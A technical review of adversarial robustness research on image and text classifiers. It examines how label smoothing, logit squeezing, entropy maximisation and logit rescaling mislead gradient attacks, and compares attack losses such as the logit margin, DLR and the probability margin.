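Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, show that the new loss equals ordinary cross-entropy plus $\alpha/K$ times the sum of the gaps between the correct logit and each wrong one. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as a gap widens, but the added term rises. The two balance when the probabilities match the targets, which happens at a gap of

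$$m = \log\left(1 + \frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\right).$$

Fu and colleagues also measured the approximate range of the logits in networks trained with different smoothing factors. With smoothing, the width of each range is close to the gap that the formula gives for ten classes:

| Smoothing factor | Target, correct class | Target, each wrong class | Gap with the lowest loss | Measured range of logits |
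|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | unlimited | −5.00 to 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 4.51 | −0.55 to 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2.40 | −0.30 to 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 |

Logit squeezing keeps the labels unchanged and penalises large logits. It adds $\beta\,\|z\|_F$ to the loss, where $\|z\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared logits in a training batch. If a batch contains one image with logits 4, 2 and 0, the first class is correct and $\beta = 0.5$, then the cross-entropy is 0.14 and the penalty is 2.24. Halving the logits raises the cross-entropy to 0.41 but cuts the penalty to 1.12, so the total falls from 2.38 to 1.53.

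Entropy maximisation subtracts a multiple of the prediction entropy, $\lambda H$, from the cross-entropy. This is the confidence penalty of Pereyra and colleagues. If all the wrong classes are equally probable, the loss is lowest when $\lambda p m = 1$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $m$ is its logit gap. For ten classes and $\lambda = 2$, $p$ is about one third and $m$ is about 1.5, which are almost the same values that label smoothing gives with a factor of 0.74.

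Even when label smoothing and entropy maximisation favour the same output, they act differently on a network whose output is far from it. Pereyra and colleagues give the derivative of the entropy with respect to logit $i$ as $p_i(-\log p_i - H)$, which approaches zero as the output becomes peaked. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.9999 and nine wrong classes share the rest equally. Label smoothing with a factor of 0.74 then pushes the correct logit down about 300 times as hard as entropy maximisation with $\lambda = 2$.

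Pereyra and colleagues wanted better accuracy on ordinary test data, and a smoothing factor of 0.1 worked best for them on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Many of the robustness experiments use factors between 0.74 and 0.95, which leave the correct class's target probability only 0.05 to 0.26 above every other class's.

### What adversarial training does to the gap and the gradient

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, came to these methods by asking how adversarial training works. They estimate the $L_\infty$ step that moves an input from its correct class $y$ to another class $j$ as

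$$\epsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_1}.$$

The numerator is the logit gap. The denominator, which they call the gradient gap, is the fastest rate at which a sign step can close the logit gap. The ratio is the same kind of linear estimate as Cubuk and colleagues', for a sign step aimed at one class.

To test the estimate, Shafahi and colleagues compared the share of images whose $\epsilon_L$ exceeded a perturbation budget with the accuracy left after a real single-step attack.

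| Network | Budget | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy, step on cross-entropy | Accuracy, step on logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.3 | 0% | 7.05% | 0.23% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.3 | 56.73% | 95.25% | 95.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8/255 | 0% | 13.33% | 10.64% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 54.97% | 56.22% | 55.57% |

They call the estimate a good ballpark figure on MNIST, but that description is generous because the prediction was 57% and the measured value was 95%. The prediction for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is very good, but only for a single-step attack. A 20-step PGD attack with the same budget reduced that network's accuracy to 45.84%, so the minimum perturbation size for some images must be smaller than $\epsilon_L$.

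The formula suggests that training can make an attack need a larger step by widening the logit gap, shrinking the gradients of the logits, or aligning those gradients so that lowering the correct logit also lowers the others. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training narrowed the logit gap on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it shrank the gradient gap much more, so the ratio of the logit gap to the gradient gap rose. They explain the narrower logit gap by proposing that a network makes more mistakes on attacked images, and cross-entropy then favours less certain outputs.

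*Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports that, on a sample of 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images, adversarial training reduced the correct class's logit gap from 10.55 to 6.12, a fall of 42%. It also reduced the norm of the matrix of logit gradients from 72.26 to 10.69, or to about a seventh. This norm limits how fast any gap can close near the input, although it isn't the closing rate towards a particular class.

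Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, found the same narrowing in ResNet-18 networks. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's gaps clustered near zero, and few exceeded five. Within that network, the images with large gaps were the ones that tended to withstand attack. The network is still more robust than the standard one despite its smaller gaps, because the closing rate differs far more between the two networks than the gap does.

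### Is overconfidence the cause?

Adversarially trained networks are less confident and harder to attack, but this does not show that lower confidence makes a network safer. Training on attacked images could lower the confidence and the closing rate separately, in which case lowering the confidence by some other means would not help. Cubuk and colleagues' results also count against the simple claim that overconfidence makes a network vulnerable, because accuracy under attack rose as outputs became more peaked.

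Seguin and colleagues came close to separating the two. They trained student networks on clean CIFAR-10 images to reproduce the logits of an adversarially trained teacher, then altered the logits that the students had to copy. They measured adversarial accuracy with two strong multi-step attacks from AutoAttack. The teacher's adversarial accuracy was 41.5%.

| What the student copied | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
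|---|---|---|
| The teacher's logits | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| The top logit in its place, the others shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the teacher's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| The teacher's logit values in an ordinary network's class order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

The last two students learned from targets that were as balanced as the robust teacher's for each image, because reordering logits changes neither the prediction entropy nor the logit gap. These students gained almost no robustness, so the first student's gain must depend on which classes the teacher gave relatively high probabilities for each image. Keeping the top three logits in place preserved almost 80% of the first student's robustness, and keeping the top seven preserved about 99%.

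Seguin and colleagues conclude that simple penalties on the logits are unlikely to produce robust networks. Balanced targets were not enough to make the network robust in this experiment, but it covers only one architecture, and a method that changes the training images as well as the logits could still do better.

They also say that robust responses in general require small gaps, but their training curves give some reason to doubt this. Late in adversarial training, the largest logits on the training images grew until their distribution resembled that of an ordinary network, yet the network stayed robust. The gaps on test images, however, remained small.

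### Squeezing and smoothing with noisy images

Shafahi and colleagues hoped that directly narrowing the logit gap would also shrink the gradients. On MNIST, label smoothing shrank the gradient gap, but the logit gap also collapsed, and $\epsilon_L$ fell slightly. Networks trained with only label smoothing or only logit squeezing had 0% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.3.

Adding random Gaussian noise to the training images changed the results. Noise alone, with a standard deviation of 0.5, gave between 11% and 12% accuracy under the same attack. Adding label smoothing with a factor of 0.2 raised this to 76.8%, and adding logit squeezing with a weight of 2 instead raised it to 79.1%. Adversarial training gave 93.2%. With noise, smoothing made the logit gradients smaller and better aligned. Squeezing made them smaller and widened the logit gap, even though it penalises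 large logits.

The same networks look different under a transfer attack. Shafahi and colleagues computed PGD perturbations on an ordinary network and applied them to the others. Accuracy was 89.7% with noise alone, 89.5% with noise and smoothing, and 89.5% with noise and squeezing. The balancing had raised accuracy by about 65 points against an attack that used the network's own gradients, and by nothing against one that didn't. That is what we'd expect if the noise did the useful work and the balancing mostly spoiled the gradients. (Transfer attacks miss many perturbations, so this one could also have missed a real gain.)

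On CIFAR-10, label smoothing and logit squeezing appeared to beat adversarial training against the attacks in the table, which all have a budget of 8/255. Label smoothing used a factor of 0.95 and noise of 20 on the 0-to-255 scale, and logit squeezing used a weight of 10 and noise of 30.

| Attack | Smoothing and noise | Squeezing and noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.88% | 90.49% | 87.25% |
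| FGSM | 75.25% | 72.08% | 56.22% |
| PGD, 20 steps, cross-entropy | 43.00% | 52.30% | 45.84% |
| PGD, 20 steps, logit difference | 41.29% | 49.73% | 46.90% |

The squeezed network's accuracy was 16 points higher than the adversarially trained network's under FGSM and about 3 points higher under 20-step PGD on the logit difference. When Shafahi and colleagues ran that PGD attack for more steps, the squeezed network's accuracy fell to 45.33% at 40 steps, 42.36% at 100 and 40.94% at 1,000. They acknowledge that it is less robust than the adversarially trained network under such long attacks. Restarting the 20-step attack on cross-entropy from nine random points lowered accuracy less, from 52.3% to 49.86%. They don't report an attack that combined many steps with many restarts.

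FGSM is also a poor guide to which balanced network is best. Raising the noise from 20 to 30 in the smoothed network lowered accuracy under FGSM from 75% to 65% but raised it under 20-step PGD on cross-entropy from 43% to 54%. When PGD used the logit difference as its loss, both networks had about 41% accuracy. Another smoothed network had 2% accuracy under FGSM and 34% under 20-step PGD. A 20-step attack should never do that much worse than a single-step one, so unless the figure is an error, PGD failed on many images that FGSM caused the network to misclassify.

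On CIFAR-100, a network trained with logit squeezing kept 26.0% accuracy under 200-step PGD, compared with 16.5% for an adversarially trained network. The comparison overstates the advantage of squeezing, because the adversarially trained network was trained against an attack of only two steps.

### Logit squeezing under restarted attacks

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) introduced logit squeezing and several related penalties in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. One of these, clean logit pairing, pushes pairs of unattacked images towards similar logits. They reported that clean logit pairing was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets.

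In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) disputed this. They trained their own squeezed networks with noisy images, as Kannan and colleagues had, and searched for the most effective PGD settings. The perturbation budgets were 76.5 for MNIST and 16 for the other two datasets, on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Network | Accuracy, usual PGD settings | Larger and more steps | The same with restarts |
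|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, logit squeezing | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

The usual attack on MNIST took 40 steps of size 2.55, while the strongest took 200 steps of size 50 from each of 10,000 random starting points. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack took 400 steps of size 4 from each of 100 starting points. Clean logit pairing did no better against the strongest attacks, with accuracy falling from 62.4% to 4.1% on MNIST and from 2.8% to 0% on CIFAR-10.

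About 93% of the squeezed MNIST network's apparent robustness therefore came from the attack failing. Under the usual settings, someone comparing the two CIFAR-10 networks would have ranked the squeezed one above the adversarially trained one. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the failures to a distorted loss surface with many local maxima, where a gradient attack gets stuck unless it happens to start in a good place.

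These results predate those of Shafahi and colleagues, who used heavier squeezing in most of their experiments. On MNIST, however, one of their networks had almost the same recipe as Mosbach and colleagues' network, with a squeezing weight of 0.5 and noise of 0.5. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 72.4%, close to the 70.6% in the table, and it would probably have done about as badly under 10,000 restarts. The CIFAR-10 recipes differ more, and the fall to 41% after 1,000 steps is much milder, so it is less clear how far the objection applies to CIFAR-10.

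### Label smoothing without noise

*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that label smoothing improved robustness to FGSM, multi-step FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack without increasing training time. The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers).

Fu and colleagues at first got even stronger results. An MNIST network trained with label smoothing kept 99.03% accuracy under FGSM, while one trained without it had 0% accuracy. They then ran a wider set of attacks, with a budget of 8/255, on a CIFAR-10 network. They used a smoothing factor of 0.9 because it gave the highest accuracy under PGD.

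| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 20 steps, cross-entropy | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 20 steps, logit difference | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| PGD aimed at different classes, 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| PGD with automatic step sizes | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD from varied starting points, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.13% |
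| FGSM transferred from an ordinary network | 50.31% | 84.75% |
| PGD transferred from an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

For at least 67% of the test images, FGSM failed to find an adversarial perturbation that existed within the budget. FGSM also did worse with the smoothed network's own gradient than with another network's. Both attacks take one step, so the smoothed network's gradient must often have pointed in a worse direction than the other network's.

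The remaining explanation is the way the logits themselves vary around the image, because two explanations from earlier cases don't fit here. Rounding can't have erased the gradient, because an output with a logit gap below 1 is far from fully peaked. The balance of the wrong classes' probabilities, which misdirected FGSM in the three-class classifier, can't be the main cause either. The logit difference doesn't depend on that balance, and PGD did no better with it as the loss than with cross-entropy.

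Fu and colleagues found further support for this when they ran Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack twice, starting once from the original image and once from a black one. The smoothed network's accuracy was 37.83% when the attack started from the original image and 8.49% when it started from the black one. For an adversarially trained network, the starting point changed accuracy by only one percentage point. The original image, where every FGSM attack starts, was an unusually bad starting point for attacking the smoothed network.

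Fu and colleagues say they don't know why smoothing has this effect. They still recommend it where a low level of defence is enough, because it adds almost no computation and keeps clean accuracy high. The transfer results weaken that recommendation, because an attacker who trains an ordinary network on the same task can defeat the smoothed one without seeing its gradients.

### Entropy maximisation, with and without adversarial training

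Jin and colleagues compared entropy maximisation with label smoothing, each alone and combined with adversarial training. They set $\lambda$ to 2 and used the matching smoothing factor, 0.74 for CIFAR-10. The adversarial training used a budget of 8/255. The table shows ResNet-18 accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Attack and budget | Ordinary | Entropy maximisation | Label smoothing | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and entropy maximisation |
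|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 94.71% | 95.15% | 86.47% | 87.87% |
| FGSM, 4/255 | 37.05% | 72.37% | 74.00% | 69.21% | 72.96% |
| PGD, 10 steps, 4/255 | 3.27% | 58.45% | 66.07% | 68.33% | 71.26% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 4/255 | below 0.1% | 21.12% | 24.60% | 67.51% | 69.63% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 8/255 | below 0.1% | 5.01% | 6.26% | 43.03% | 45.95% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 16/255 | below 0.1% | 0.70% | 0.93% | 10.26% | 19.56% |

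Entropy maximisation matches adversarial training against FGSM without lowering clean accuracy. But with 40 PGD steps at the same budget, the entropy-maximised network's accuracy drops by 51 points, while the adversarially trained network's drops by 2. A 10-step PGD attack transferred from an ordinary network also reduces the entropy-maximised network's accuracy to 35.84%, compared with 58.45% when the attack uses its own gradients.

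Jin and colleagues conclude that balancing alone helps only against small perturbations, but even this may overstate the benefit. At a perturbation size of 4/255, accuracy fell from 58% with 10 attack steps to 37% with 20 and 21% with 40, and it was still falling when they stopped adding steps.

Random search is normally hopeless against images with thousands of pixel values. With 10,000 random tries per image, it still changed the labels of 70 of the 487 images on which PGD had failed against the smoothed network. It changed 20 of 368 for entropy maximisation and 0 of 493 for adversarial training.

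The linear estimate is badly wrong for these networks. Entropy maximisation cut the average logit gap from 10.55 to 1.31 and the norm of the logit gradients from 72.26 to 3.44. The average ratio of gap to norm was 2.81, against 0.64 for adversarial training, so by the linear estimate the network should have been much more robust than the adversarially trained one. But under a 20-step $L_2$ attack of size 0.5, its accuracy was 16.6%, compared with 59.1% for the adversarially trained network. Its gradients were small at the image but not nearby. The correlation between the gap-to-norm ratio and the perturbation size that an unlimited $L_2$ attack needed was 0.83 for the ordinary network but only 0.48 with entropy maximisation.

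Combining entropy maximisation with adversarial training gave more durable gains. It improved on adversarial training alone by about 3 points at the training budget and 9 points at twice that budget, or by 1 and 7 points when the attack used the logit difference as its loss. Jin and colleagues also designed an attack against this defence, using cross-entropy with smoothed labels and searching for the most damaging smoothing factor. Under this attack, about 7 points of the gain remained at 16/255. Random search found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed, and the ratio of gap to norm again predicted the perturbation size well, with a correlation of 0.81.

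These gains may depend on the details of training. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tried label smoothing in adversarial training that used extra images labeled by a classifier. Smoothing only those uncertain labels reduced robustness, with no clear relation between the smoothing factor and how much robustness fell.

### Evaluations from 2025

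*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on many qualities, provides indirect evidence. It reports that AutoAttack pushed nearly all networks without robust training below 10% accuracy. In two of its comparisons, a change to the training set-up raised accuracy under a mix of FGSM and PGD but left it unchanged under AutoAttack, although the differences weren't statistically significant. The paper doesn't single out label smoothing, but this pattern agrees with what Fu and colleagues found. It still uses FGSM and PGD as its main test, partly because AutoAttack leaves so little accuracy to compare.

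*DeepTrust* (2025) applies a form of label smoothing to Android malware detectors. It mixes each true label with the prediction of another model, a random forest, so the target depends on the app and isn't spread evenly over the classes. Giving that prediction a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 improved detection under attacks on the apps' features. Large weights worsened detection under attack, while performance on unattacked apps hardly changed.

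## Rescaling the probabilities of a finished classifier

Rescaling the logits of a finished network changes the balance of its predicted probabilities without moving its class boundaries, whereas training can change both. Rescaling is therefore the cleanest test of how balance affects an attack. If the attack succeeds less often after rescaling, it has missed perturbations that still exist.

An attacker who can read the logits can rescale them too, as Carlini and Wagner did against distilled networks.

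### An overconfident and a nearly uniform text classifier

Raina and colleagues ran this test on DeBERTa, using the same film reviews and four attacks as in their study of training temperature. The classifier's mean confidence was 97.1%. A low temperature raised it to 99.98%, and a very high one lowered it to 50.00007%, making the two classes almost equally probable. Clean accuracy was 88.96% in every case. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent.

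| Attack | Original | Overconfident | Overconfident, calibrated | Nearly uniform | Nearly uniform, calibrated | Nearly uniform, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.39 | 37.71 | 31.39 | 31.21 | 31.52 | 31.44 |
| TextFooler | 17.82 | 54.35 | 17.82 | 20.98 | 21.89 | 17.82 |
| PWWS | 20.42 | 59.29 | 20.45 | 25.17 | 27.58 | 20.86 |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11 | 65.60 | 21.64 | 32.18 | 31.52 | 21.98 |

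Under PWWS, the overconfident classifier looked almost three times as robust as the original. For at least 38% of the reviews, PWWS found an adversarial version against the original classifier but not against the overconfident one. BERT and RoBERTa, two other language models, gave similar results.

Raina and colleagues explain that extreme confidence confines the predicted probabilities to a narrow range, which gives the attack a noisy signal about which edits help. Much of this noise probably comes from rounding, because temperature doesn't otherwise change how edits rank when there are two classes. Any edit that leaves the overconfident classifier's logit gap above about 17 gets the same score, a probability of exactly 1.

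The nearly uniform classifier has a milder version of this problem. Single-precision numbers just above 0.5 are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart, so only about a dozen of them lie between a tie at 0.5 and the mean confidence of 0.5000007. That is still enough to distinguish a large effect from a small one, which fits the smaller rise in accuracy.

With more than two classes, balance can also change the ranking itself. At a high temperature the correct class's probability is approximately

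$$p_y \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{z_y - \bar z}{K\,T},$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of all the logits. An attack that lowers $p_y$ then lowers the correct logit relative to the average, although the label depends only on the strongest rival. On AGNews, a set of news articles with four topics, making the outputs nearly uniform raised accuracy under PWWS from 42.3% to 70.8%. But on Twitter messages with six emotion labels it rose only from 11.8% to 15.2%, so the number of classes doesn't predict the size of the effect.

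### Recalibrating before the attack

Raina and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the attacker's temperature. Plain calibration, which they also applied to the networks trained at a high temperature, minimises the loss on validation texts:

$$T_a = \arg\min_T \sum_i -\log p_{y_i}(x_i; T).$$

The rescaling uses gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and at most 5,000 steps. On the overconfident classifier, it lowered mean confidence to 90.4%, close to the clean accuracy, and accuracy under attack returned almost to its original level.

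Calibration failed on the nearly uniform classifier. Mean confidence fell from 50.00007% to 50.00004%, so the outputs barely changed and became slightly more uniform. Raina and colleagues suggest that finding the right temperature is harder here because it must lie between 0 and 1, whereas for an overconfident classifier it can lie anywhere above 1.

The flatness of the loss seems a more important obstacle. A confidence of 0.5000007 corresponds to a logit gap of about $2.8\times10^{-6}$. At a temperature of 1, the loss for such a review changes by only about $1.4\times10^{-6}$ per unit of temperature. At the stated learning rate, 5,000 steps would lower the temperature by less than 0.0001, or by less than 0.1 if the program sums the loss over the roughly 1,070 validation reviews instead of averaging it, but the attacker needs a temperature of around one millionth. An overconfident classifier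 doesn't have this problem because its mistakes have very large losses, which give gradient descent a steep slope to follow.

The other procedure attacks the validation texts at several temperatures and searches for the one that gives the lowest adversarial accuracy. It doesn't use the slope of the loss. Raina and colleagues observed that this accuracy first falls and then rises as the temperature changes, so a standard one-dimensional search (the Brent–Dekker method) can find the minimum. They chose the temperature using only DeepWordBug, and it also worked for the other three attacks. Each temperature requires a new round of attacks, whereas plain calibration needs only predictions on ordinary texts. A company that serves the model might also notice so many similar queries.

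A transfer attack was a poor substitute for recalibration. One form of adversarial training produced a classifier with 99.97% confidence and 61.1% accuracy under PWWS. Adversarial texts computed on an ordinary classifier lowered that accuracy to 50.0%, while recalibration lowered it to 23.1%.

### What carries over to FGSM

These four attacks search over words or characters instead of taking a single gradient step, so we can't use their results to estimate how much larger a step FGSM would need on a rescaled classifier. The reasoning that rescaling leaves the decision boundaries unchanged still applies to FGSM, as does the remedy of computing the attack at a better temperature.

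FGSM also fails on overconfident outputs. It uses only one gradient, and if that gradient has been rounded to zero, the attack returns the original input. A word search can still find a successful edit by chance when most scores are equal.

Nearly uniform outputs make a word search fail because it has to compare probabilities that differ only in their last few digits. FGSM doesn't have this problem when there are two classes. It uses prediction minus label, which is close to −0.5 for one class and 0.5 for the other, so rounding removes nothing important.

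With more than two classes, balanced outputs can still make FGSM step in a poor direction, as they did for the three-class classifier at temperature 10.

### Rescaling image classifiers

Gradient attacks on images have given misleading results with both peaked and balanced outputs. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on a defended CIFAR-10 network with peaked outputs, dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without rescaling, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to measure the network's robustness much more accurately.

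The evidence for balanced outputs comes from geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), which gives more weight to training images that PGD can push across a boundary in few steps. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the logits by 10 while computing the attack, which is the same as using a temperature of 0.1. They compared GAIRAT with ordinary adversarial training and with friendly adversarial training, which uses attacked images that are only slightly misclassified. The budget was 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale. PGD+ is a stronger version of PGD with 40 steps and five random starts.

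| Training method | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, logits × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |
| Adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |

GAIRAT looks like the most robust method in the table at the usual scale, but it does worst when each network is attacked at the scale that works best against it. The unscaled figures come from earlier papers, so small differences between columns may not mean much. Hitaj and colleagues note that running PGD for 200 small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so adding steps would not have exposed the problem.

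Hitaj and colleagues attribute the result to a restored gradient, citing Croce and Hein's experiment. But Croce and Hein divided the logits, while Hitaj and colleagues multiplied them. Multiplying makes the outputs more peaked, so it can't recover a gradient lost to rounding. More likely, the gradient turned towards the strongest wrong class, as it did in the three-class classifier at lower temperatures.

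Rounding can explain why the same scaling weakened the attack on the other two networks. Multiplying the logits by 10 turns a gap of 1.7 into 17, which is about where the probability of the correct class rounds to 1.

Therefore, no single temperature is best for every network, or even for every image. An attacker can avoid searching for a temperature by choosing a loss that depends less on the scale of the logits.

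### The logit margin

The simplest choice is the logit margin, which Carlini and Wagner used against distilled networks:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i\ne y} z_i - z_y.$$

The difference $z_{\max} - z_y$ between the largest wrong logit and the true class's logit is negative while the classifier is right and positive once it is wrong. Its gradient is $\nabla_x z_{\max} - \nabla_x z_y$. Because this gradient contains no probabilities, a peaked output can't make it vanish, and a balanced output can't turn it towards several classes at once. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 shortens the gradient without changing its direction.

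In the three-class classifier, FGSM on the logit margin finds the minimum perturbation of 0.667 at every temperature. It also finds this minimum when the third logit is 0.5, where FGSM on cross-entropy needed a perturbation of 1.25 and rescaling by the logit gap didn't help.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example in which changing the temperature cannot fix the direction of the cross-entropy gradient. A linear classifier has the weight vectors $(0,-1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, so the input $(0,-1)$ gets logits of 1, 0 and 0. The two wrong classes have equal probability at any temperature. The cross-entropy gradient therefore points exactly between their boundaries, along $(0,1)$, and a step in that direction changes the label only at a size of 1. The gradient of the logit margin targets just one of the two classes. A step along it changes the label at an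 $L_2$ size of 0.71, and a step along its sign does so at an $L_\infty$ size of 0.5.

The wrong class with the largest logit isn't always the best target. Another class may start with a smaller logit but gain on the correct class quickly enough, as the input moves, that its boundary is closer.

The logit margin also works with two classes, where some other losses don't. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) used it after a multi-step attack using cross-entropy had failed to bring one ballot classifier's accuracy to zero. That attack could change each pixel to any value, and so turn any ballot image into any other, which means all the remaining accuracy was due to the attack failing.

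### The difference-of-logits ratio

Although the direction of the logit margin's gradient doesn't depend on scale, its length does, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could still hide it. They proposed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the numerator and denominator equally, and adding a constant changes neither. The loss is the same for a peaked output and for a balanced one made from it by raising the temperature. With only two classes there is no third logit, so *Busting the Paper Ballot* kept just the numerator, which is the logit margin.

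Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks trained to resist $L_\infty$ attacks. They used both ordinary PGD with momentum and Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table gives average adversarial accuracy.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the logit margin or DLR lowered the average by 4 to 5 points, with little difference between the two. On individual networks, however, the logit margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. The choice of loss made little difference for $L_2$ attacks.

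The denominator has a cost for a single-step attack. While the input is correctly classified, the gradient of DLR is

$$\frac{1}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}\Big[\nabla_x(z_{(2)}-z_{(1)}) - \rho\,\nabla_x(z_{(3)}-z_{(1)})\Big], \qquad \rho = \frac{z_{(1)}-z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

The step raises the logit of the second-ranked class but also lowers that of the third. When those two logits are equal, $\rho$ is 1 and the correct class drops out of the gradient. In the linear example with logits of 1, 0 and 0, a step on DLR moves from one wrong class towards the other and needs a size of 1, the same as a step on cross-entropy. A multi-step attack can correct its direction once one wrong class has a higher logit than the other, but a single-step attack uses only the first gradient.

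### Jitter and the probability margin

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, kept softmax but fixed the range of its inputs:

$$\hat z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\alpha\,\frac{z}{\|z\|_\infty}\right), \qquad L_{\text{Jitter}} = \|\hat z + \mathcal N(0,\sigma) - t\|_2.$$

Here $t$ is the one-hot label vector, and $\mathcal N(0,\sigma)$ is random noise that makes the attack try different wrong classes. Once the attack succeeds, Jitter divides the loss by the size of the perturbation, so that later steps search for a smaller one. After the division by $\|z\|_\infty$, no logit gap can exceed $2\alpha$, which keeps peaked outputs from being rounded. For networks with tiny logits, the same division moves the probabilities further apart, making the output more peaked. Unlike DLR, Jitter changes when a constant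 is added to all the logits.

Schwinn and colleagues tested logit rescaling on 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness. In two of them, even the most confident prediction had a probability below 0.51. On one of these two, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 52.34% accuracy. Rescaling the logits alone cut accuracy to 18.29%, and the full Jitter loss cut it to 7.54%. Jitter gave the lowest accuracy on all 19 networks, but on most of them it beat the next-best loss by one percentage point or less.

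The fall from 52% to 18% is strong evidence that cross-entropy can miss perturbations when outputs are balanced, but logit size can't fully explain it. Rescaling the logits doesn't change the direction of a sign step on the logit margin, yet that loss left 47.78% on the same network, while DLR left 21.33%. DLR and Jitter both divide by a quantity that changes with the input, which can also change the gradient's direction. This may have mattered more than the scale itself.

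The probability margin replaces logits with probabilities:

$$L_{\text{PM}} = \max_{i\ne y} p_i - p_y.$$

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, show that its gradient is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients:

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{PM}} = p_y\,\nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla_x \log p_{\max},$$

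where $p_{\max}$ is the largest wrong probability. One term moves away from the correct class and the other moves towards its strongest rival.

This loss depends on scale. As the output becomes peaked on the correct class, both terms shrink to zero, so it has the same rounding problem as cross-entropy. It works much better for balanced outputs, because the direction of its gradient approaches that of the logit margin as the temperature rises. In the three-class classifier at temperature 10, its gradient is proportional to $(0.346, -0.161)$, and FGSM finds the minimum of 0.667.

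On 29 of the most robust published networks, PGD lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 1.56 points more with the probability margin than with the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin. The extra drop averaged 1.22 points on ImageNet. That comparison excluded cross-entropy with logits rescaled by their gap, which Yu and colleagues later refined. Xie and colleagues list its results separately, and in ordinary PGD it lowered accuracy more than the probability margin did on 28 of the 29 networks.

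### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Yu and colleagues compared several losses in a 100-step PGD attack on 30 networks. Three of their CIFAR-10 networks show how much the best loss varies. The first is from the defence that Croce and Hein had rescaled. The second was trained with a method that also perturbs the network's weights, and the third with one that gradually enlarges the training perturbations. AutoAttack, which takes at least 4,900 steps, is the reference.

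| Loss | Level-set training | Adversarial weight perturbation | Max-margin adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.12% | 63.18% | 47.69% |
| Logit margin | 40.07% | 60.51% | 48.66% |
| DLR | 45.10% | 60.60% | 48.69% |
| Cross-entropy, rescaled | 40.12% | 60.09% | 47.05% |
| AutoAttack | 39.77% | 60.04% | 39.76% |

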